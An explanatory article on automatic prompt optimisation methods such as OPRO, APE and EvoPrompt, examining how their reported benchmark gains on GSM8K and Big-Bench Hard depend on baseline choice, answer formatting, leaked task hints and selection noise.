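# Automatic prompt optimisation and what its benchmark gains show about model capability

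## What is searched and what is measured

Automatic prompt optimisation is a set of methods for finding the instruction that helps a language model do best at a given task. A program, usually another language model, writes many candidate instructions, tries each on questions with known answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Researchers report higher benchmark scores with these methods than with hand-written prompts, by a few percentage points in some papers and by tens of points in others.

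A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and on its prompt, the text it is given. Prompt optimisation changes only the prompt, so the person running the search doesn't need access to the weights and only has to send text to the model and read its output. The model that answers the questions is called the scorer model, and the model that writes new prompts is called the optimiser model. One model can do both jobs.

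Prompt optimisation has something to search for because wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the search method OPRO, gives an example. The scorer model was PaLM 2-L, a Google model without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. Each test placed a short phrase at the start of the model's answer to each of 1,319 school arithmetic problems. The model got 71.8% right with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." With a blend of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", it got 49.4%. That is 22.4 percentage points below the best phrase, or about 295 problems, and the meaning of the words does not explain the difference.

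Later models still have this sensitivity, but in a different form. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), models with instruction training may no longer need carefully chosen examples, but they still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded benchmark problems and found that the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across valid phrasings averaged 74.7 points over eight models and three benchmarks. This figure shows how far wording can move a score, not the effect of a typical rewording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrases changed individual answers while average accuracy stayed stable.

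### Two benchmarks and the usual baselines

Much of the work on prompt search uses GSM8K, the source of the arithmetic problems above, and Big-Bench Hard. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 human-written problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each gets 4 × 24 / 16 = 6. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and they estimated that fewer than 2% contain errors serious enough to invalidate the question.

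Big-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a larger benchmark with over 200. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the makers of Big-Bench Hard dropped tasks that had too few examples, no human scores for comparison or no simple way of marking, and then dropped every task on which the best model already beat the average human rater. The remaining tasks include working out dates, evaluating true-or-false expressions and naming the shape that a line of drawing code produces. No task has more than 250 questions.

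Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that eight of the tasks in Big-Bench Hard have only two possible answers and another five have at most five, so guessing already scores well. They also report that the latest models had passed 90% on Big-Bench Hard, so gains on it tend to come from older or smaller models.

On both benchmarks, the baseline prompt usually involves chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) produced it by putting solved questions in the prompt before the new one. In their illustration, the model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved question in its prompt gave only the answer, but wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and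 3 + 6 = 9 when the same question included the reasoning. Eight examples with reasoning raised the GSM8K score of PaLM 540B, an earlier Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Wei and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations on a smaller model, LaMDA 137B. They had the model print a row of dots before answering, to see whether it only needed more computation, and they placed the reasoning after the answer, to see whether the examples only brought out relevant knowledge. Accuracy stayed at about 6% in both tests, while ordinary chain of thought raised it to 14.3%.

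Kojima, Gu and colleagues then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step." to the prompt raised an OpenAI GPT-3-family model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. They tried sixteen phrases on an easier arithmetic set, where the model scored 17.7% without any added phrase. It scored between 45.7% and 78.7% with phrases that encouraged reasoning, and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!". They left open how to produce better phrases automatically, which is the problem prompt search addresses.

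Every gain is measured against a baseline prompt, and the choice of baseline can change the size of the gain severalfold. These are the GSM8K test accuracies, in per cent, that Yang and colleagues measured for four baselines. text-bison is an instruction-trained Google model, and the third phrase comes from an earlier paper on automatic prompt generation.

| Baseline prompt | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
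|---|---|---|
| (empty string) | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way … | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 | 64.4 |

OPRO's best prompt for PaLM 2-L scored 80.2%, 46.2 points above the empty string and 8.4 points above Kojima's phrase. Yang and colleagues report the latter gain as "8%" in their abstract, meaning percentage points; the relative gain is nearly 12%. The baselines also rank differently on the two models, so a strong baseline for one model may be weak for another.

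### The search as an optimisation problem

Write *q* for a question, *y* for its correct answer, *M(q; p)* for the scorer model's output when the prompt is *p*, and *s* for the marking rule, which usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a prompt on a set of questions *D* is then the mean mark, a form that *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) sets out as the standard objective:

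$$S(p, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,y) \in D} s(M(q; p),\, y)$$

The search looks for the prompt with the highest score on the training questions, and the gain compares that prompt with the baseline prompt *p*₀ on test questions that the search never used:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; S(p, D_{\text{train}}), \qquad \text{gain} = S(p^*, D_{\text{test}}) - S(p_0, D_{\text{test}})$$

Many methods use the training questions to write new prompts and a separate set of validation questions to choose the best one.

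No program can score every possible string of text, so in practice *p*\* is the best prompt the search tried. The search can't follow a gradient, as engineers do when they train a model's weights, because a prompt is a sequence of words and an outside user sees only the output. It has to work by trial and error. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the common loop: start from one or more seed prompts, score them, keep the most promising, have a language model write similar ones, and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

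*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) contains a small and fairly typical example of prompt optimisation. The researchers split 100, 200 or 300 questions equally between a training set and a validation set, and kept separate test questions for the end. They ran the current prompt on the training questions and collected the ones the model got wrong. They put the prompt and these failures into a meta-prompt, the text that makes the optimiser model write new prompts. In it, they told the optimiser model to analyse the errors and revise the prompt while preserving the task and the output format. They ranked the revisions by validation accuracy and carried the best forward. After three rounds, they scored the winner on the test questions.

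Methods differ mainly in how they propose new prompts. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) argues that most optimisers can rewrite any part of a prompt at every step, which makes progress slow and hard to control. Other designs give the optimiser model a scored list of past attempts, or one parent prompt to alter. The simplest design, random search, ignores earlier scores when it generates new candidates. Scoring and selection stay much the same across methods, and so do the ways they can give misleading results.

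### Elicitation and the lower bound

People who test models for dangerous abilities use prompts for capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has without teaching it anything new. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts as one technique, along with access to tools, choosing the best of many responses, and scaffolds, which are programs that lead a model through a task in steps. It cites research that equates the effect of such techniques with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who skips these techniques risks judging a model harmless because poor prompting hid what it can do.

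*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs for the task. The model possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability itself. One good prompt is therefore enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but no number of failed prompts can show that it doesn't, because someone may still find a better one. In the notation above, ability at a task is the maximum of *S* over all reasonable prompts, and the score under any one of them is a lower bound on it. The headroom is the best score that any prompt could give minus the baseline's score.

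Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best to write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked and failed, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. Without that third attempt, the paper might have reported that the model could not do the task. Scaffolds can have the same effect on a larger scale. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored about 33% on a benchmark of software repairs with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release.

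A score is a lower bound on ability, however, only if the right answers come from ability at the task. A score of 50% on one of Big-Bench Hard's two-answer tasks gives no such bound, since random guessing would do as well. Prompt search makes the condition harder to meet because it selects for whatever raises the score. The higher score it returns may be a tighter lower bound, or may no longer be a lower bound.

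### Four explanations of a gain

A higher score under the winning prompt can come from four places, and a single gain can mix several of them.

The model may have had the ability but not used it. Kojima's phrase is a prime example, since it raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7% with the same weights, and its five words contain no arithmetic. If a search has found a prompt that draws out an unused ability, the gain should carry over to new questions and to other benchmarks of the same skill, and the responses should contain working that was missing under the baseline prompt.

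The model may also have given the right answer under the baseline prompt, but the marking missed it. Marking programs use a fixed rule to pick the final answer out of the response. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues' baseline scored 12.7% with one wording of the request for a final answer. That is far below chance, which suggests that many responses did not register as a yes or a no. With the plain wording "The answer is", the same model scored 54.3%. Chain of thought scored 54.8% and 52.3% under the two wordings, so it looks like a gain of 42 points with the first and a loss of 2 with the second. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that a length limit on responses can cut off a sound solution. A gain that came from format will shrink when experimenters re-mark the baseline's responses, by hand or with a more forgiving rule, and rerun any that hit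 the length limit.

A prompt can also carry information about the benchmark. Kazemi and colleagues found that in the shape-naming task of Big-Bench Hard, drawing code with three "L" commands always means a triangle. A prompt that contained this rule would raise the score without improving the model's grasp of geometry. Held-out test questions share the pattern, so the gain in the formula above would still look sound. Reading the prompt would reveal the problem, as would testing on similar questions without the pattern, where the gain would collapse. There is no sharp boundary between such information and legitimate instruction. Greenblatt and colleagues accept a prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional and reject one that includes a French–English dictionary, but much task-specific advice falls between the two. The scaffolds behind the 62.2% above are hard to classify,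 because the best ones often build in knowledge of the benchmark.

Last, the winning prompt may have scored highest by chance. Yang and colleagues searched with a fifth of each Big-Bench Hard task, which is at most 50 questions. On a random sample of that size, a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If a search tried 100 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the best would score around 85%. Real candidates answer the same questions, so their errors overlap and the inflation is smaller, but it always favours the winner. Because of this selection noise, the winning prompt's score drops on new questions. The formula for the gain avoids this by using separate test questions, but the problem returns if a researcher compares several finished prompts on the test set and reports the best.

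## OPRO: proposing prompts from a scored list of earlier ones

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) gives the optimiser model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and instructs it to write a better one. A program scores the new prompt, adds it to the list and repeats the process. Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on Google and OpenAI models from 2023, which are now several generations old. Researchers still use OPRO as a reference point, and *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) describes it as the representative way to use a language model as a general-purpose optimiser.

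Some other methods tell the optimiser model how to change a prompt. For example, one version of APE, the method in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), asks a model for prompts similar in meaning to the best ones so far. OPRO asks only for a prompt that scores higher. Yang and colleagues expected the model to work out from the list what the good prompts have in common and build on that.

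### A first test on problems with known answers

They first checked whether a language model can learn anything from such a list, using problems whose best answer they knew. In one, they generated 50 noisy data points along a straight line, and the model had to find the line's slope *w* and intercept *b*. It saw only the 20 best guesses so far, each with its error, and had to propose another without seeing the points or the formula for the error. When the list showed the error falling as (*w*, *b*) went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was most likely to try (8, 4) next. It found a slope of 15 and an intercept of 14 after about 17 different guesses on average. It needed about 116 to find a slope of 36 and an intercept of −1, a pair far outside the range of the starting guesses.

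The other problem was to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 points, GPT-4, the cheaper OpenAI model gpt-3.5-turbo and Google's text-bison all found the shortest route in each of five test problems. With 50 points, none of them found it. GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest, gpt-3.5-turbo's 133% and text-bison's 220%, while a simple textbook rule came within 10%. The models also sometimes repeated an answer from the list right after writing that they would give a new one.

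A scored list can therefore guide a model when the problem is small and similar answers have similar scores. But similar prompts often have very different scores. The blended phrase on GSM8K, for example, did far worse than similarly worded prompts. Yang and colleagues say this makes the search harder, and it is one reason OPRO writes several prompts at each step.

### How one step works

The meta-prompt contains the scored list, three sample questions and a request for a new text. Shortened and reworded, the version for GSM8K looks like this:

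> Here are some texts with their scores, from lowest to highest. A higher score is better.
>
> "Let's figure it out!" (61)
> "Let's solve the problem." (63)
> [up to 18 more texts and scores]
>
> The next examples show where your text will go. An answer counts as right only if it matches the one given.
>
> Beatrix has 30 books, Alannah has 20 more than Beatrix, and Queen has a fifth more than Alannah. How many do they have in all? [YOUR TEXT GOES HERE] Correct answer: 140.
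> [two more examples]
>
> Write a text that is different from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

The placeholder shows the optimiser model what kind of text it has to write. With PaLM 2-L as the scorer model, the text opens the answer and the model continues from there. With the instruction-trained text-bison, the text goes before or after the question. The search then repeats four operations:

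1. The program sends the meta-prompt to the optimiser model eight times and collects up to eight new prompts.
2. The scorer model answers the same fixed set of training questions under each new prompt.
3. The program adds the new prompts and their accuracies to the list, and keeps the 20 best.
4. It draws three sample questions at random from the training questions and builds the next meta-prompt.

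The eight replies differ because Yang and colleagues set the optimiser model's temperature to 1.0. Temperature controls how random each word choice is. To minimise the effect of chance on the score, they set the scorer model's temperature to 0, which makes it always pick the most likely next word.

The wording of OPRO's meta-prompt depended on the optimiser model. The OpenAI models got a request for a concise instruction that would apply to all the problems. PaLM 2-L works best when it has a pattern to continue, so its meta-prompt was mostly a list of scored texts. One of these was "A dime", with an accuracy of 4%. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) kept the same basic layout when it tried the method on small open models.

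For GSM8K, the fixed set of training questions was a random 3.5% of the 7,473 available, or about 262. A run lasted 200 steps by default, which gives the number of answers that the scorer model has to write:

$$200 \text{ steps} \times 8 \text{ prompts} \times 262 \text{ questions} \approx 420{,}000$$

The optimiser model writes only 1,600 short texts, so almost all the cost comes from scoring. Scoring every prompt on the full training set would have taken about 12 million answers. On Big-Bench Hard, with at most 50 training questions per task, a run takes up to 80,000 answers, and all 23 tasks together take nearly 1.8 million with one scorer model. In the notes to their published code, Yang and colleagues warn users about unexpectedly large bills and suggest using fewer questions or steps.

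### From "Let's solve the problem" to "Take a deep breath"

The best-known OPRO run used PaLM 2-L as the scorer model on GSM8K. The optimiser model was PaLM 2-L-IT, a version of the same model with instruction training. These are the prompts that marked the main advances, with their accuracy on the training questions:

| Step | Prompt | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 |
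| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

The first six steps added 17.7 points and used about 12,600 answers from the scorer model, or 3% of the full budget. The next 101 steps added 2 points, which is about five of the 262 training questions and too few to show that the later prompt was better. The 1,319 test questions give stronger evidence, since "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3% on them and "Take a deep breath" scored 80.2%, a difference of about 51 questions.

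The average quality of the eight new prompts also rose in jumps, usually a few steps after the search had found a much better prompt. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the list, because one good prompt among 20 has little influence on what the optimiser model writes. Over the next steps the model writes a few similar prompts, which replace the worst ones on the list, until the list is good enough that all eight new prompts are better than before.

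Other runs on GSM8K followed a similar pattern. With text-bison as the scorer and an empty string as the seed prompt, training accuracy rose from 57.1% to 67.0% in four steps. It reached 70.1% by step 29, with a long, chatty prompt about writing an equation, perhaps drawing a diagram, and checking the work before submitting it. In a third run, PaLM 2-L served as both scorer and optimizer. The seed prompts were an empty string, which scored 32.2%, and "The answer is", which scored 33.3%. Accuracy reached 61.3% with "Here you go:" at step 11 and 75.1% with "Let's do it:" at step 13. Neither phrase contains any advice about arithmetic, so PaLM 2-L must have been able to solve many more of these problems than its scores under the seed prompts suggested.

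### Which parts of the design matter

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. Most of these tests used text-bison as the scorer model, with GSM8K and a Big-Bench Hard task on judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They ran each variant three times, which is enough to show large effects but not small ones.

The search improved faster and reached higher scores when the list put the best prompts last than when it put them first or in random order. Yang and colleagues suspect that the optimiser model is influenced most by text near the end of the meta-prompt, as other researchers had found for language models in general. If so, part of OPRO's success comes from the model imitating the last few prompts in the list, which are the best ones.

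Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the search did worse when the meta-prompt left out the scores and kept only the order. The order already shows which of two prompts is better, so the scores presumably help by showing how much better it is. *LLM-AutoDiff* (2025), which describes a different optimiser, reports that keeping a running record of the best prompts consistently gave better results in its tests than keeping little or no history. It suggests that the record helps the optimiser model avoid changes that have already failed.

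The sample questions were essential because, without them, the optimiser model could only guess the task from the earlier prompts. Yang and colleagues blame the lack of such questions for the poor results they got from EvoPrompt, a rival method that combines pairs of old prompts. Ten sample questions were no better than three, perhaps because they crowded out the scored list. Choosing questions that the scorer model had got wrong worked about as well as choosing them at random, which is surprising because many other methods rely on such errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that the optimiser model cannot find the cause of a mistake from the wrong answer alone.

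The OPRO experiments also varied the number of prompts per step from 1 to 16 while keeping the total number of prompts the same. Eight worked best overall. With fewer per step, one unlucky batch can send the search in a bad direction, and with more, the optimiser model gets fewer chances to learn from the results. In a test without the step-by-step search, the model wrote 50 prompts in one go, and none beat the seed prompt on GSM8K.

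Temperature also had a clear best value, the default of 1.0. At 0 and 0.5 the optimiser model often wrote the same prompt for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it more often ignored the list.

The seed prompt mattered much more when the scorer model was PaLM 2-L than when it was text-bison. With text-bison, an empty string and two plain requests to solve the problem led to similar results. With PaLM 2-L, the runs that started from "Let's think step by step." scored higher than the others throughout. A weak seed prompt slows the search because prompts resembling it stay on the list for many steps. The run that found "Take a deep breath" started from one of the weaker seeds, so its 80.2% may be below what OPRO could have reached with the same budget.

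### Test results on GSM8K

Yang and colleagues tried several optimiser models with each scorer model. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the best prompt from each combination. They picked these prompts by their test scores, which makes the search look somewhat better than it is. The last column shows where the prompt was placed when text-bison was the scorer.

| Source of the prompt | PaLM 2-L | text-bison | Position for text-bison |
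|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 71.8 | 65.6 | before the question |
| OPRO, PaLM 2-L-IT | 80.2 | 64.4 | before the question |
| OPRO, PaLM 2-L | 79.9 | – | – |
| OPRO, text-bison | – | 68.5 | after the question |
| OPRO, gpt-3.5-turbo | 78.5 | 66.5 | after the question |
| OPRO, GPT-4 | 74.5 | 62.7 | before the question |

On PaLM 2-L, the best prompt from each of the four optimiser models beat the best baseline, "Let's think step by step.", by 2.7 to 8.4 points. GPT-4's prompt scored lowest of the four, although GPT-4 was the strongest optimiser model. The prompts had little in common. PaLM 2-L's was "Break this down.", while gpt-3.5-turbo's was a full sentence saying that a bit of arithmetic and a logical approach would lead to the solution.

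Yang and colleagues report that their best prompts match the accuracy PaLM 2-L reaches with worked examples that include the reasoning. On the older PaLM 540B, Kojima and colleagues had measured 43.0% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step." and 56.9% with worked examples. OPRO closed that kind of gap with a single sentence, which is useful because a sentence is shorter and nobody has to write out solutions. It did not reveal a new level of ability, since anyone who had tested PaLM 2-L with worked examples would already have seen a score of about 80%.

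OPRO's gains on text-bison are much smaller. Its best prompt scores 68.5%, which is 2.9 points, or about 38 questions, above the best baseline, a phrase that Zhou and colleagues had found by automatic search (65.6%). It is 4.1 points above the best hand-written baseline, Kojima's phrase (64.4%).

Even this small gain may not come from the wording. The two OPRO prompts that beat the 65.6% baseline came after the question, while all the baselines came before it. The two OPRO prompts placed before the question scored 64.4% and 62.7%, no better than Kojima's phrase in the same position. The winning prompt, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", also means nearly the same as Kojima's. Yang and colleagues did not report a score for Kojima's phrase after the question, so their results can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new position.

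### Counting the wins on Big-Bench Hard

Yang and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the 23 Big-Bench Hard tasks, with PaLM 2-L-IT as the optimiser and an empty string as the seed prompt. They report that the resulting prompts beat "Let's think step by step." by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 tasks with text-bison.

These counts include the training questions, on which the search had chosen its prompts. The appendix to their paper lists the test accuracies separately, along with those for the empty string, so it is possible to count again under stricter conditions:

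| Tasks with a gain of more than 5 points, out of 23 | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| Over "Let's think step by step.", all questions | 19 | 15 |
| Over "Let's think step by step.", test questions only | 17 | 10 |
| Over the better of that phrase and the empty string, test questions only | 14 | 6 |

The last row matters because "Let's think step by step." is often a poor baseline on these tasks. With PaLM 2-L, it scored lower than the empty string on 11 of the 23. Someone who wanted a good prompt without running a search would at least try both and keep the better one. Compared with the better of the two, the average gain on test questions falls from 15.0 to 9.6 points for PaLM 2-L and from 10.4 to about 6 points for text-bison. Choosing the better baseline by its test score favours the baselines a little, so the fair estimates of the gains are probably slightly higher.

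The gains on text-bison are also very uneven. A few tasks with very large gains raise the average gain over Kojima's phrase to 10.4 points, while the median is 4.5. For PaLM 2-L the median gain is 13 points, so the improvement is much more widespread.

### Where the "up to 50%" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, OPRO's prompts beat human-designed ones "by up to 50%" on Big-Bench Hard. That figure is in percentage points and comes from a single task. The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, for that task and others with large changes.

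| Task | Scorer model | Empty string | "Let's think step by step." | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | PaLM 2-L | 22.5 | 4.5 | 54.5 |
| Judging sentences about sports | PaLM 2-L | 41.5 | 46.5 | 88.0 |
| Counting objects | PaLM 2-L | 27.0 | 46.5 | 86.5 |
| Recommending a film | PaLM 2-L | 83.0 | 52.5 | 90.5 |
| Tracking swapped objects | PaLM 2-L | 23.5 | 61.5 | 16.5 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | text-bison | 68.5 | 6.0 | 73.0 |
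| Finding when a person was free | text-bison | 43.0 | 43.5 | 81.0 |
| Recommending a film | text-bison | 64.0 | 63.0 | 90.0 |

The 50 points are the difference between 4.5% and 54.5% in sorting words. The gain over the empty string is still large, at 32 points, and it was not a fluke of one run, because two other searches with gpt-3.5-turbo as the optimiser model reached 52.0% and 44.5% on the same task. The winning prompt was "Alphabetical order of given words:". Since PaLM 2-L continues from the prompt, the sorted list is the natural next thing to write. "Let's think step by step." leads it towards an explanation instead, which may be why that phrase did so badly.

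The pronoun task is the clearest example of a gain created by the choice of baseline. With text-bison, OPRO's prompt beat Kojima's phrase by 67 points but the empty string by only 4.5. The phrase scored 6%, far below what guessing would give on a task with a few fixed options. Most likely, it changed the form of text-bison's responses so that the marking program could not find the answer, as seems to have happened to Kojima's own baseline on StrategyQA. The problem is milder on the film task with PaLM 2-L, where OPRO's prompt beat the phrase by 38 points and the empty string by 7.5.

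Some of the gain on the sports task, which exceeds 40 points against either baseline, may come from answer format. The task calls for a yes or a no, and both baselines scored below 50%, so some of their responses probably had the wrong form. OPRO's prompt ends by stating when to answer "yes" and when to answer "no". A search with gpt-3.5-turbo produced a prompt about the integrity of sports journalism that did not mention the form of the answer, and it scored only 57.5%. This suggests that format matters, but the two prompts differ in many other ways, and determining how much of the gain came from format would require examining the responses.

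Other gains are harder to dismiss. For counting objects, OPRO's prompt for PaLM 2-L introduces a list of the objects with their counts, so the model writes down each item before it gives the total. This is chain of thought suited to the task, and it scored 40 points more than the general phrase. In another task, text-bison reads where witnesses saw someone during the day and has to work out when that person could have visited a certain place. The winning prompt describes a method of finding the periods when nobody knows where the person was, then ruling out those when the place was closed. Both baselines scored about 43%, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the rise to 81.0%.

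### Failed and uneven runs

OPRO can also end with a prompt that is much worse than the baseline. In the task of tracking swapped objects, several people exchange things and the model has to identify who holds what at the end. PaLM 2-L scored 61.5% with Kojima's phrase and 16.5% with OPRO's prompt, which begins "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball", as if it were the end of one particular puzzle. OPRO's prompt also scored lower on the training questions, 32% against 58%, so the search had failed to find anything as good as a well-known phrase.

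The empty seed prompt was probably part of the cause. It scored 14% on the training questions, and the search ended with a prompt that was better but still poor. A search with gpt-3.5-turbo that started from "Let's solve the problem." reached 63.5% on the test questions. A user can avoid such losses by including the standard phrases in the initial list, which guarantees that the final prompt does at least as well as they do on the training questions.

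Changing the optimiser model could also change the result greatly. On a task about who is lying, PaLM 2-L scored 52.0% with the prompt PaLM 2-L-IT found and 91.0% with the one from gpt-3.5-turbo, although both searches started from an empty string. On the sports task, PaLM 2-L-IT found the better prompt, by 30.5 points. A single run of OPRO is therefore an unreliable guide to the best score a prompt could give. If Yang and colleagues had used only PaLM 2-L-IT, PaLM 2-L would have seemed hardly better than chance at telling who was lying.

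In a few cases, text that nobody had meant as an instruction scored well in the search. The highest-scoring prompt for PaLM 2-L on questions about a table of penguins was "Here is my new text:", which looks like the optimiser model's introduction to its answer. It scored 71.8%, against 69.2% for the empty string.

A later team at Google got much less from OPRO. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, ran it on tasks from Big-Bench Hard with a newer version of text-bison. They started from the prompt "Let's think step by step." and limited the search to scoring 32 prompts. Average test accuracy rose 2.7 points, from 60.3% to 63.0%. In Yang and colleagues' results for text-bison, OPRO gained 10.4 points over the same phrase. Three other search methods, also limited to 32 prompts, gained between 4.7 and 7.8 points in the later study.

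Wan and colleagues also used a different optimiser model, so the smaller gain has several possible causes. The small budget is probably one. When Yang and colleagues searched for a prompt for the task of finding when a person was free, text-bison's training accuracy rose from 36% to only 42% by step 2, after about 16 prompts. It reached 54% at step 18 and 72% at step 41, after more than 300 prompts.

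## Mutation and evolution of prompts

Unlike OPRO, many search methods prescribe how the optimiser model should change a prompt, for example by rewording it, combining it with another or fixing a list of mistakes. They differ mainly in how much information the optimiser model gets. The simplest give it one old prompt to paraphrase, and evolutionary methods give it several. The most recent methods add the scorer model's full responses and written comments on what went wrong.

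### Guessing an instruction and rewording it

APE, the method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, needs no seed prompt. It gives a language model some inputs with their correct outputs and has it guess the instruction behind them. The request describes a friend who received an instruction and five inputs and wrote an output for each, and the model completes the sentence "The instruction was". In one task, "cougar, flea" has the output "cougar", "whale shark, dog" has "whale shark", and "coyote, tiger" has "tiger". The natural guess is that the instruction was to name the larger animal, since the third pair rules out copying the first one. APE collects many guesses, scores them on training questions and keeps the best.

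After selecting the best-scoring prompts, Zhou and colleagues' method can ask a model to reword them without changing their meaning, score the new versions, and repeat. This second stage adds little. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) quotes Zhou and colleagues' finding that quality "seems to stabilize after three rounds", which led Zhou's group to drop the repetition. A request for a paraphrase doesn't tell the model which questions the old prompt failed on or why, so the model can only try other wordings of the same idea.

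APE's best-known prompt is "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...", which OPRO used as one of its baselines.

### Crossing two prompts

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and alter them, and discard the worst. The usual operators change each element of a solution independently, which would quickly turn a sentence into nonsense. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a language model, GPT-3.5, to combine and alter the prompts. Its starting population includes both hand-written and model-generated prompts.

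In the genetic version of EvoPrompt, the program draws two parents at random, with a probability proportional to their scores. A prompt that scores 80% is therefore only a third more likely to become a parent than one that scores 60%. The optimiser model then performs a crossover and a mutation. As an illustration, take these two parents for a task on film reviews:

> Decide whether the review is positive or negative.
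>
> Read the text carefully and name the feeling it expresses.

Crossover combines parts of each parent prompt and might produce "Read the review carefully and decide whether the feeling it expresses is positive or negative." Mutation then changes some of the words, for example to "Read the review carefully and judge whether its overall tone is positive or negative." Once the program has made as many new prompts as there are old ones, it scores them all and keeps the better half of the combined set.

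The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. That algorithm takes three solutions **a**, **b** and **c** and computes

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{a} + F(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{c})$$

where *F* controls the size of the change. It then mixes **y** with an existing solution **x**, and the result replaces **x** if it scores higher. EvoPrompt translates each operation into words. The optimiser model finds the parts in which two random prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, works them into the best prompt so far, and crosses the result with the prompt whose turn it is. Guo and colleagues reason that wording which two surviving prompts share has probably helped them survive, so the method leaves it alone.

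Both versions were tested on Alpaca-7b, a small open model, with seven sets of texts to classify. The differential version scored higher than APE on all seven and matched or beat the hand-written instructions. Two sets account for three quarters of its total gain over those instructions. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 63.7% on sorting questions by type, and from 49.8% to 75.6% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The second task has only two possible answers, so the hand-written instruction did no better there than guessing. On the three sets where the hand-written instructions already scored around 90%, the search added between 0 and 1.5 percentage points.

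Guo and colleagues also report gains of up to 25% over hand-written prompts on Big-Bench Hard. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) later tested the differential version of EvoPrompt on the same benchmark, using Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the scorer, and one result shows how such gains can arise. On a yes-or-no task about cause and effect, the model scored 2.2% with the manual prompt and 40.4% with EvoPrompt's, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The manual prompt must have led to responses that the marking program could not read, and many of the responses to EvoPrompt's prompt probably had the same fault.

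### Starting from generic prompts

EvoPrompt gives the optimiser model no questions from the task, so any information about the task has to come from the starting population of prompts. Yang and colleagues tested EvoPrompt and OPRO on GSM8K from two seed prompts that contain no such information, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer." They used PaLM 2-L as the scorer model and gpt-3.5-turbo as the optimiser model. Accuracy rose with OPRO and fell with EvoPrompt. EvoPrompt keeps an old prompt unless a new one scores higher, so the fall was presumably in the accuracy of the new prompts, not of the best prompt it had kept.

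Crossing the two seeds only produces another general remark about solving a problem and giving an answer, and nothing in the procedure can introduce arithmetic. *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) found the same pattern. EvoPrompt's searches on GSM8K ended with "Let's tackle the problem together." and "Let's solve the problem.", while OPRO reached 89.0% with an instruction to extract every number and the relationships between them.

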